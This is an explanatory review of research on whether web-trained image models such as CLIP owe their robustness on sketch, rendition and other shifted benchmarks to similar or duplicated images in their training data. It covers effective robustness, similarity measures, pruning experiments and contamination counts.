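# Train–Test Similarity and Domain Contamination as Explanations of Web-Scale Models' Robustness

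## Web-trained image models and the test sets they are said to generalize to

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "fire truck". Through the 2010s, researchers trained most classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. These models did well on new photographs of the same sort but much worse on drawings, paintings and photographs taken in unusual ways. Images that differ systematically from a model's training data are out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model. The less a model's accuracy drops on such images, the more robust it is.

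In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reported that the best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, no better than a standard network trained on ImageNet itself. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic depictions, which was about 51 points above that network, and 60.2% on a test set of sketches, about 35 points above it.

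Web images, however, include many renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, cartoons and other depictions with simplified or flat texture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic style classifier to estimate that renditions make up at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images, or about 16 million. The corresponding lower bound for ImageNet is 0.4%, or about 5,000 images. CLIP may therefore recognize objects in these styles because it generalized from photographs, or because its training data included millions of renditions. Both explanations predict high scores on the usual tests, so distinguishing them requires retraining experiments.

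### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space shared by images and text. The model is trained on large batches of images that already have captions, so nobody has to label them. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption (a high cosine similarity) and away from those of the other captions in the batch. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the text that accompanied a given image from 32,768 snippets.

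Classification then needs only the names of the categories. To sort pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", the text network embeds both phrases, and the model chooses the phrase whose embedding is closer to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model receives no labeled examples of the task. Researchers often average the embeddings of several phrasings for each category.

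OpenAI saw this as a reason to trust the scores, because a model that never trains on a benchmark cannot tune itself to the benchmark's quirks. As a check, the company fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's image features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven robustness test sets did not improve. This argument counts against tuning to ImageNet, but the web may still supply plenty of pictures like those in the robustness tests. One result in the announcement hints at this. CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, against 99.75% for people, which OpenAI gave as an example of poor generalization to images that the training data did not cover. Radford and colleagues likewise suggested that the gain on ImageNet-R probably reflects creative content in the training data.

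OpenAI kept its 400 million image-text pairs private, so outside researchers mostly study LAION-400M, an open collection of about the same size. Models trained on it show the same puzzling robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compares small CLIP models. The one trained on LAION-400M scores 62.9% on ImageNet, 49.4% on sketches and 73.5% on ImageNet-R, while the same architecture trained on OpenAI's data scores 63.4%, 42.3% and 69.2%.

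LAION-400M contains many duplicate and near-duplicate images. The 2023 study removed these to produce LAION-200M, which has 199 million images. CLIP scores less than one point lower on each of the three tests when trained on this set instead of LAION-400M. The smaller size makes retraining practical, and most of the later experiments start from LAION-200M. The deduplication compares training images only with one another, so copies of test images can remain in the set.

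### The test sets

The ImageNet training set used in these studies comes from a 2012 competition and has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. Many of the images come from the photo site Flickr. The standard test set contains images of the same kind. Over the following years, researchers assembled other test sets whose images differ in some way from ImageNet's. These use all or some of the ImageNet categories, except for DomainNet, which has its own.

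- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories. An ImageNet-trained model has learned from color photographs with fine texture, and here it gets neither.
- ImageNet-R (for "renditions") covers 200 of the categories in paintings, sculptures, patterns and other artistic forms.
- DomainNet sorts its pictures by style into photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick drawings and infographics, so that one can train on one style and test on another.
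- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, at odd rotations and from odd viewpoints. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet, whose photographs tend to show things the usual way up and in the usual places.
- ImageNet-V2 is a second attempt at ImageNet's own test set by the original recipe. The pictures look much the same to a person, yet most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on it, apparently because of small differences in how crowd workers selected the images.
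- ImageNet-A consists of photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that one particular ImageNet-trained network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because it consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models weaker than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Several later studies exclude it for this reason.

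The other test sets are called "OOD" by comparison with ImageNet. Sketches are OOD for an ImageNet model because ImageNet has hardly any sketches, but the label does not carry over to a model with different training data. Researchers still used it for CLIP. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on generic web data. To avoid having to settle this, they defined robustness by the difference between two test sets.

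### Effective robustness

That definition goes back to Taori and colleagues, and it addresses a problem in comparing models with different standard accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5, and its small advantage may exist only because it is a better classifier overall. A measure of robustness has to remove the part of shifted-test accuracy that standard accuracy already explains.

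Taori and colleagues collected 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and plotted each one's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the standard test. On a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x by ln(x/(1 − x)) and so stretches the ends of the range, the points fall close to a straight line. For ImageNet-V2 the fit is nearly perfect, and for ObjectNet the line accounts for 95% of the variance. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

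ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. On a plot this is the model's vertical distance from the line. An ordinary ImageNet model has ρ near zero, however accurate it is.

For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model on LAION-200M together with ImageNet's training images. It reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. For a model at about 68.3% on ImageNet, the line predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the CLIP model's effective robustness on that test set is about 50 − 14 = 36 percentage points.

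*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard models on a wider range of tests. It found that CLIP was more robust to natural shifts, the category that includes all the test sets above, but generally showed no improvement on the other tests.

### A baseline that depends on the test set

The line β comes from ImageNet models on an ImageNet test, but CLIP models usually aren't trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the standard test, the YFCC models generally looked more robust than the ImageNet models. With a standard test made from YFCC images, the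 order mostly reversed. A model does somewhat poorly on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each training set. The line becomes a plane,

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b),

where expit undoes the logit and the weights w₁, w₂ and b come from a regression over all the models. For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images, average effective robustness over four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to zero. The fit improved enormously too: on ImageNet-R a single line explained 22% of the variance among ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, and the plane explained 98%. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness.

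The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in ρ between models with different training data. It is much more doubtful that it solves the puzzle about sketches. The correction doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on sketches, and the mismatch with ImageNet can hardly account for the 36 points in the example, where the model had ImageNet's own images in its training data. Shi and colleagues also held out their additional standard test from LAION, so it presumably contains renditions in roughly LAION's proportions, and a model that has learned to recognize renditions will do better on it for that reason. Controlling for LAION accuracy may therefore remove part of the effect in dispute. Shi and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the shifted tests may be less OOD, or not OOD at all, for models trained on web data.

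### Tracing the robustness to the data

Researchers were already suspicious of the training data before CLIP. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that more diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Some models trained on a billion Instagram images did extremely well on ImageNet-R, but they warned that such data may contain renditions that ImageNet lacks. The amount of data did not seem to explain the result. Models trained on 100 million Flickr images showed no gain on ImageNet-R, and training on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 without moving models off the line. However, a network trained to withstand deliberately perturbed images, with no extra data, was 22.7 points above the line on ImageNet-R. Its standard accuracy was low, but evidently a model can be well above the line without training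 on many renditions.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find which of these differences explained its robustness. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (which images it contains), learning from language, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They ruled out size based on the earlier subsampling results.

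The slides *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, present main experiments that compare training on ImageNet or YFCC images, each with and without language. For ImageNet with language, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with these captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their category labels. The two followed roughly the same line on the shifted tests, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. These models were weak, and the best caption format reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about models at CLIP's level.

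The cell for YFCC without language partly makes up for that. The team first trained the image network on the YFCC-15M images without their captions, by having it match altered versions of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a plain classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one category name.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
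| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then category labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier used almost no language but had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways changed robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no gain. From these results, Fang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on a large, diverse set of unlabeled images.

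Nguyen and colleagues then tested how much the choice of web data matters by training CLIP separately on six sources, including YFCC, LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and RedCaps, a collection from Reddit. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and RedCaps the most robustness on ObjectNet, while all six produced practically the same line on ImageNet-V2. Models trained on an even mix of YFCC and LAION fell between those trained on either source alone, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Robustness was still in between when they used all the data from both sources, which doubled the total to 30 million images.

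Robustness to sketches and robustness to odd viewpoints therefore vary separately, and each depends on the source of the training images. This is what we would expect if models do well on the kinds of image their training data cover. But neither Fang's team nor Nguyen's counted the sketches in their sources or removed them, and a source rich in sketches could differ from the others in many other ways. Attributing robustness to the training distribution also leaves several explanations open. A wide enough variety of photographs might teach a model what a dog looks like well enough for it to recognize one in a line drawing. The data might also contain close matches of the test images themselves, or millions of drawings that share the test images' style without closely matching any of them.

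## Measuring how similar a test set is to the training data

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find the training images that resemble a given test image. Nobody can compare 50,000 sketches with 400 million web images by eye, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) use a trained CLIP model. They pass two images through its image network and take the cosine similarity of the resulting embeddings, which they call perceptual similarity. Comparing pixels directly wouldn't work, because shifting a drawing slightly to the left can change its pixel values a lot. Perceptual similarity can in principle range from −1 to 1. Pairs that score close to 1 are practically the same picture, and pairs with lower scores resemble each other less.

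### Nearest neighbors from both sides

Let D be a training set, T a test set and s(t, x) the perceptual similarity of a test image t and a training image x. Each test image has a nearest neighbor in the training set, and each training image has one in the test set. This gives two quantities:

s_test(t) = max over x in D of s(t, x)

s_train(x) = max over t in T of s(t, x).

The first measures how well the training data match a given test image. The second measures how close a given training image is to its nearest test image, which helps in deciding which training images to remove.

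Suppose the test set consists of three sketches and the training set of four images, with these invented similarities:

| Training image | Sketch of a dog | Sketch of a teapot | Sketch of a violin | s_train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sketch of a dog | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Painting of a teapot | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Photograph of a beach | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
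| **s_test** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 | |

The dog sketch has a close match in the training data, but the violin sketch has none. The violin sketch's nearest neighbor is the painting of a teapot, but the painting's nearest neighbor is the teapot sketch, so two images need not be each other's nearest neighbors. If we remove the two training images with the highest s_train, the values of s_test fall to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If we remove the two with the lowest s_train, s_test does not change.

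Adding images to a training set can raise s_test but never lower it, so a very large set has an advantage. A smaller set can still be closer to a particular test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M is generally closer than ImageNet's training set to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but ImageNet's training set is closer to ImageNet's own test photographs, although it is about 300 times smaller. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, they found no significant difference between the two training sets.

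### Similarity and accuracy

CLIP classifies test images more accurately when they are more similar to their nearest neighbor in the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbor in that dataset had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of sketches that had a duplicate there. Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed these figures by grouping test images into similarity intervals of width 0.05 and averaging accuracy within each. They found the same upward trend on the other ImageNet test sets and on two unrelated tasks, labeling celebrities in eyeglasses as male or female and distinguishing land birds from water birds in images with water backgrounds.

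Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so 35% is high for sketches with nothing close to them in the training data. But CLIP still misclassified about three in ten sketches whose duplicates it had trained on, perhaps partly because a caption from the web may not use ImageNet's name for the object.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that the similar images cause the accuracy. To test that, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION-200M and trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images at a time, in one of three ways:

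- Near-pruning removes the images with the highest s_train first.
- Far-pruning removes those with the lowest s_train first.
- Random pruning ignores similarity and serves as the control for the smaller size of the training set.

Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning, and far-pruning had comparatively little effect. The damage also depended on which test set guided the pruning. Near-pruning against ImageNet-Sketch did more harm on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while near-pruning against ImageNet's test photographs did more harm on those photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The team repeated the experiment on ImageNet itself with an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18, and the choice of which images to prune generally mattered less than it did for CLIP.

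Far-pruning, which removes the images least similar to a test set, barely lowered CLIP's accuracy until half of LAION-200M was gone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then built a core set of 100 million images, keeping those closest to any of six test sets: ImageNet's own, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. CLIP trained on the core set averaged 50.71% over the six, against 50.67% for LAION-200M and 51.09% for LAION-400M. A set of the same size, made by stricter deduplication without reference to any test set, gave only 43.7%. That comparison favours the core set, since its images were chosen for their similarity to the test images, and the researchers don't recommend it as a general-purpose training set. But the results show that about 100 million of the images in LAION-200M add almost nothing to accuracy on these six tests, so the number of images alone can't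 explain CLIP's scores.

The pruning results could also mean that the images near ImageNet's categories are simply the best in LAION, with clear subjects and accurate captions, so that removing them would harm a model on any task. The team checked this on two test sets that look nothing like ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographed house numbers of SVHN. In several cases the pattern reversed, so that near-pruning raised accuracy and far-pruning lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. But the reversal did not occur in every case, and two digit tests are a narrow sample of other tasks. The different effects of pruning against sketches and against photographs are probably better evidence that what matters is the relation between the training images and the test.

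### Distances between whole datasets

Nearest-neighbor similarity considers one image at a time. Many researchers instead compute a single distance between two collections. A common choice is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarizes the embeddings of each collection by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ and compares the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) used FID with CLIP embeddings to argue that its artificially distorted photographs are further from web data than an older set of distorted photographs is. This kind of measure has a weakness for the question about sketches. If a test set consisted of 50,000 sketches copied from LAION-400M, every sketch would have s_test = 1, yet the FID between the test set and LAION-400M would be large, because the average web image is not a sketch.

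A distance between distributions also leaves out where the model makes its mistakes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns classifiers for tables of data, puts this precisely. Let p₀ be the original distribution and p₁ the shifted one, let r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) be their density ratio, and let ℓ(x) be 1 where the classifier errs and 0 elsewhere. The error rate on the shifted data is the average of r(x)ℓ(x) over p₀, so the loss of accuracy is

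Δ = E_{p₀}[(r(x) − 1) ℓ(x)].

A shift changes accuracy only by changing the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose this share is 20% on the original test. One shift raises it to 30% and another lowers it to 10%, with nothing else changed. Both shifted tests are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the original, meaning that 0.1 is the largest difference between the probabilities that the shifted and original distributions assign to the same set of inputs. But accuracy falls by 10 points under the first shift and rises by 10 under the second.

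Total variation is hard to compute for images directly. A common workaround is to train a classifier to guess which of two collections an image came from. If the collections are equally large and the classifier is right with probability a, then

total variation ≥ 2(a − ½),

with equality for the best possible classifier. An accuracy of 75% therefore guarantees a distance of at least 0.5. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this bound to compare sets of driving scenarios, and points out that the classifier's advantage over chance measures only the differences that this classifier can detect. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the collections are alike or that the classifier is blind to what separates them.

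The same classifier can also score individual images, which gives more detail than a single distance. The log-odds it assigns to an image approximate the logarithm of the density ratio, which measures how much more typical the image is of one collection than of the other. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli et al., 2026) trains such a classifier on embeddings and ranks images by its output, putting the most characteristic images of each collection at the top. The method targets rare differences, which affect at most 5% of the images and sometimes less than 1%. In one constructed case, both collections contain dogs, but only one has dogs with surfboards and only the other has dogs with motorcycles. An average over the whole collection could easily hide a difference that small.

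However, a ratio measures only relative frequency, which limits its use for judging what a model could have learned. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, so they are up to 13 times as common in a test set that contains nothing else. Yet that 7.9% is about 16 million pictures, which may be plenty to learn from. A random 1% sample of LAION-200M would have the same ratio but only about 160,000 renditions. The FID would also barely change, but values of s_test would fall because many of the close matches would be gone.

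A shift can also change which features go together without introducing any unfamiliar kind of image. *OoD-Bench* (2021) therefore estimates two numbers. Diversity shift adds up the difference in density over regions where at least one of the two datasets has practically no data. Correlation shift covers the other case, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes as a spurious correlation from training weakening or reversing at test time. Sketches shown to an ImageNet model are mainly a case of diversity shift. If the training set showed cows only on grass but plenty of other animals on both grass and beaches, and the test set showed cows only on beaches, much of the difficulty would come from the changed correlation. A search for the nearest training image might well return a similar beach and so miss this change.

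Raw distances are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as large. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) address this by scaling distances against two reference distances. They trained vision-language models on synthetic puzzles, such as polygons, colored grids and rendered scenes of simple solids from the CLEVR dataset, and wanted to show that the gains on other benchmarks didn't come from memorized images. They embedded all images with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. For each training source, they set the distance to a held-out part of the same source as 0% and the distance to ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset as 100%. Most of the benchmarks were at 70–170% from their nearest training source. Benchmarks built on CLEVR were at 8%, and 93% of their images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to some training image, so Shabtay and colleagues excluded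 those benchmarks.

The calibration makes the distances interpretable, and the result for CLEVR is clear. A high percentage is less informative, because almost anything is far from a collection of polygons and photographs set a generous upper limit. The distances are also measured only from the new puzzles. The models had already been pretrained on other data, which may contain images much closer to the benchmarks.

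### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another approach tries to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In everyday usage, a model interpolates when a new case falls between cases it has seen and extrapolates when the case falls outside them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines the usual formal definition, under which a model interpolates on a new input if the input lies in the convex hull of the training set and extrapolates otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

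In many dimensions, a new point is unlikely to fall inside the hull unless the training set is enormous. Bárány and Füredi proved that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the probability of falling inside approaches 1 as d grows if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and approaches 0 if there are fewer. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require about 11 trillion points, and 400 million points would be enough for about 69 dimensions. An image has many thousands of pixel values.

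Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They randomly selected subsets of the 512 features that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes for each image. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models practically always extrapolate, and that whether a test image falls inside the hull is therefore a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when test and training data come from the same distribution.

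Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the high dimension is only apparent. A network may encode a single underlying quantity in the activity of many units, so that its data lie along a curve. A point between two others on a curve is usually off the straight line that joins them, and so falls outside their hull. To recover the underlying space, Bonnasse-Gahot took small networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and compressed the 128 activities of their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to reconstruct the activities without loss of accuracy. In these compressed spaces, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training data.

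Balestriero and colleagues warned that reducing the number of dimensions can make points look as if they lie inside a set when they don't. No corner of a high-dimensional cube is a weighted average of the others, but when they applied eight popular dimensionality reduction methods to the corners, many appeared to lie among the rest in the resulting two-dimensional pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better justified than a picture, because the networks still classify correctly from the compressed activities. But with 16 numbers instead of eight, only about half the test images were inside, so the result depends a good deal on the chosen dimension.

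The two papers largely agree on the practical question. In the 16-dimensional case, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers much better than membership of the hull. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly. The main exception was a set of poorly performing networks on CIFAR-10, for which some distance measures didn't follow the trend. These are small networks and easy datasets, but there is a simpler reason to set the hull aside for CLIP. If ordinary ImageNet test photographs already fall outside the hull of ImageNet's training photographs, the hull can't separate them from sketches. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also places image-classification test samples outside the training hull, even in a 64-dimensional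 feature space, but describes the extrapolation as limited. It is then more useful to know how far outside the hull a test image lies, which again means measuring distance.

### Objections to embedding-based similarity

Perceptual similarity reduces all the ways two images are alike to one number. In the invented table above, the photograph of a dog scores 0.60 against the dog sketch because both show a dog. A sketch of a cat might get the same score because it matches the style. The score doesn't distinguish between these two training images, even though the difference matters in the dispute about CLIP.

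CLIP's embeddings seem to depend more on the object shown than on style. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without captions, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. Where the two models disagreed strongly about a pair of images, CLIP rated the images as similar when they showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even in different styles, while DINO responded more to color and style. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, likewise found that searching with CLIP for artworks resembling a generated picture of a dog tended to return dogs, while a network they had trained to recognize style returned works by the right artist.

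CLIP does capture style, however. Somepalli and colleagues also divided DomainNet so that the query images and the searched images showed different groups of objects, and checked whether the nearest neighbor had the same style as the query. With five styles, chance is 20%. CLIP reached 73.7%, their style network 78.3% and a standard DINO model of the same size as the CLIP model 69.4%. DINO's lower score seems to conflict with the result of Liu and colleagues, though the standard models had different training data. The split also made the task easier for CLIP, because none of the searched images showed the same object as the query. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that CLIP has some sensitivity to finer distinctions between artistic styles, but judged its representations not fully suited to the task.

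Two images can have a very high CLIP similarity and still look very different. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and part of LAION for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 under DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and found pairs with stark visual differences. The benchmark built from such pairs covers nine kinds of detail that CLIP often gets wrong, including orientation, viewpoint, number and color (listed in *un²CLIP*, 2025). This matters most for ObjectNet, which was designed to show objects at unusual rotations and viewpoints. The finding that LAION-400M is no closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet is could partly reflect the encoder's low sensitivity to viewpoint.

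A related worry is that one CLIP model supplies the similarities by which researchers explain the successes of another. If an odd sketch confuses CLIP's image network, its embedding may land in a place where few other images are. It will then have a low similarity to everything, and a second CLIP model will probably misclassify it too, whatever the training data contained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared their encoder, ViT-B/16+, with a much larger one, ViT-L/14. For each test set they computed the similarity of every image to its nearest neighbor in ImageNet's training set with both encoders and correlated the two rankings:

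| Test set | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 |

Agreement between the two encoders is good, though weakest on ObjectNet. But both are CLIP models and may make the same errors, and the comparison covers neighbors in ImageNet rather than in LAION, where the disputed matches are. An encoder trained without captions, or a style network like that of Somepalli and colleagues, would provide a more independent check.

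Similarity could also correlate with accuracy even if the similar images taught the model nothing. A plain drawing of a common object, seen from the side, is easy to recognize, and a large collection will contain many drawings like it. As one of three checks on their benchmark, Li and colleagues infer distance from difficulty, reasoning that a test on which the same models do much worse is probably further from the training data. This makes similarity and difficulty even harder to separate. They recognize that a high score could also come from good generalization, but a test may also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognize the object.

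Pruning is the best available answer to these last two objections. The test images and the encoder stay the same while the training data change, so neither how easy an image is nor a quirk of its embedding can explain why near-pruning lowers accuracy more than random pruning. But pruning can't catch matches that the encoder missed, and even the mildest version removes 50 million images, a quarter of LAION-200M, for a test set of about 50,000 sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that images removed on this scale are not very specific to the test set. Many only show the same objects or share a general style, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to close matches alone. Isolating the effect of close matches requires removing only the web images that are closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set.

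## Removing near-duplicates and highly similar images from the training data

Web data can help a model on a test most directly by containing the test images themselves. Training data that includes duplicates or near-duplicates of test images has sample contamination. A model trained on a test image with a caption naming the object may have memorized the pair, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of how well it handles new images.

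ImageNet-Sketch is an obvious candidate for having near-duplicates in the training data, because its images come from the web. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category name and kept only black-and-white results. They collected 100 images per category and deleted the wrong ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 remained, they made up the shortfall with flipped and rotated copies. LAION's images come from ordinary web pages, so the same drawing can easily end up in both collections.

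### Counting the copies

In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a test image as duplicated if any training image lay within 0.05 of it in CLIP's embedding space, a threshold that allows for small shifts and crops.

| Test set | Images | Duplicated in ImageNet's training set | Duplicated in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
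| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION-400M has far more copies of the sketches than ImageNet does, but these copies can't account for much of CLIP's score. Even if CLIP classified all 1,553 duplicated sketches correctly only because of the copies, they would have raised its accuracy by just 1,553/50,889, or about 3 percentage points. CLIP's lead over ImageNet models on sketches is more than ten times that.

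The true effect is probably smaller still. CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch overall and at most about 69% on the duplicated sketches. If a is its accuracy on all the other sketches, then

0.031 × 0.69 + 0.969 × a = 0.494,

which gives a ≈ 0.488. Leaving the duplicated sketches out of the test would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6 points.

Another method of counting duplicates gives a similar result. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) used perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that tends to stay the same after blurring, cropping or color changes, and looked for test images whose codes also occur in LAION-400M. This flagged 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R, though some matches were false alarms, mostly images with uniform backgrounds. Removing the flagged images from the tests changed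 a large CLIP model's accuracy from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R. That model was trained on LAION-2B, a separate collection of about 2.3 billion images, so the search may have missed some copies in its training data.

### Earlier checks for overlap

Even before LAION existed, researchers worried about copies of test images in training data. One remedy is to delete the copies before training. For *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2019) removed just under 50,000 duplicates and near-duplicates of their test images from JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset, and saw no drastic difference in the results. But this method works only for test sets chosen in advance, so each new one would require another expensive training run.

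For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's team therefore left the copies in the training data and estimated their effect afterwards. They first looked for copies with CLIP's own embeddings, but the embeddings were unreliable. Images of two different soccer balls could have almost perfect similarity, while two versions of one picture of fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity if they were resized by different methods. This is a reason to treat the counts in the table above as approximate. The team instead trained a separate network to match images with cropped, resized, rotated and recolored versions of themselves. They used it to divide each test set into images with and without copies in the training data, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole set with its accuracy on the images without copies.

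Across 35 datasets, the median share of test images with copies in the training data was 2.2%. The largest estimated gain in accuracy from these copies was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs of which 12.1% had copies. On a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had copies but the estimated gain was only 0.2 points, possibly because the captions of those copies often didn't mention the place. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and that the copied images might be easier or harder than the clean ones. For example, many of the detected copies in one video dataset were black transition frames, on which CLIP did badly.

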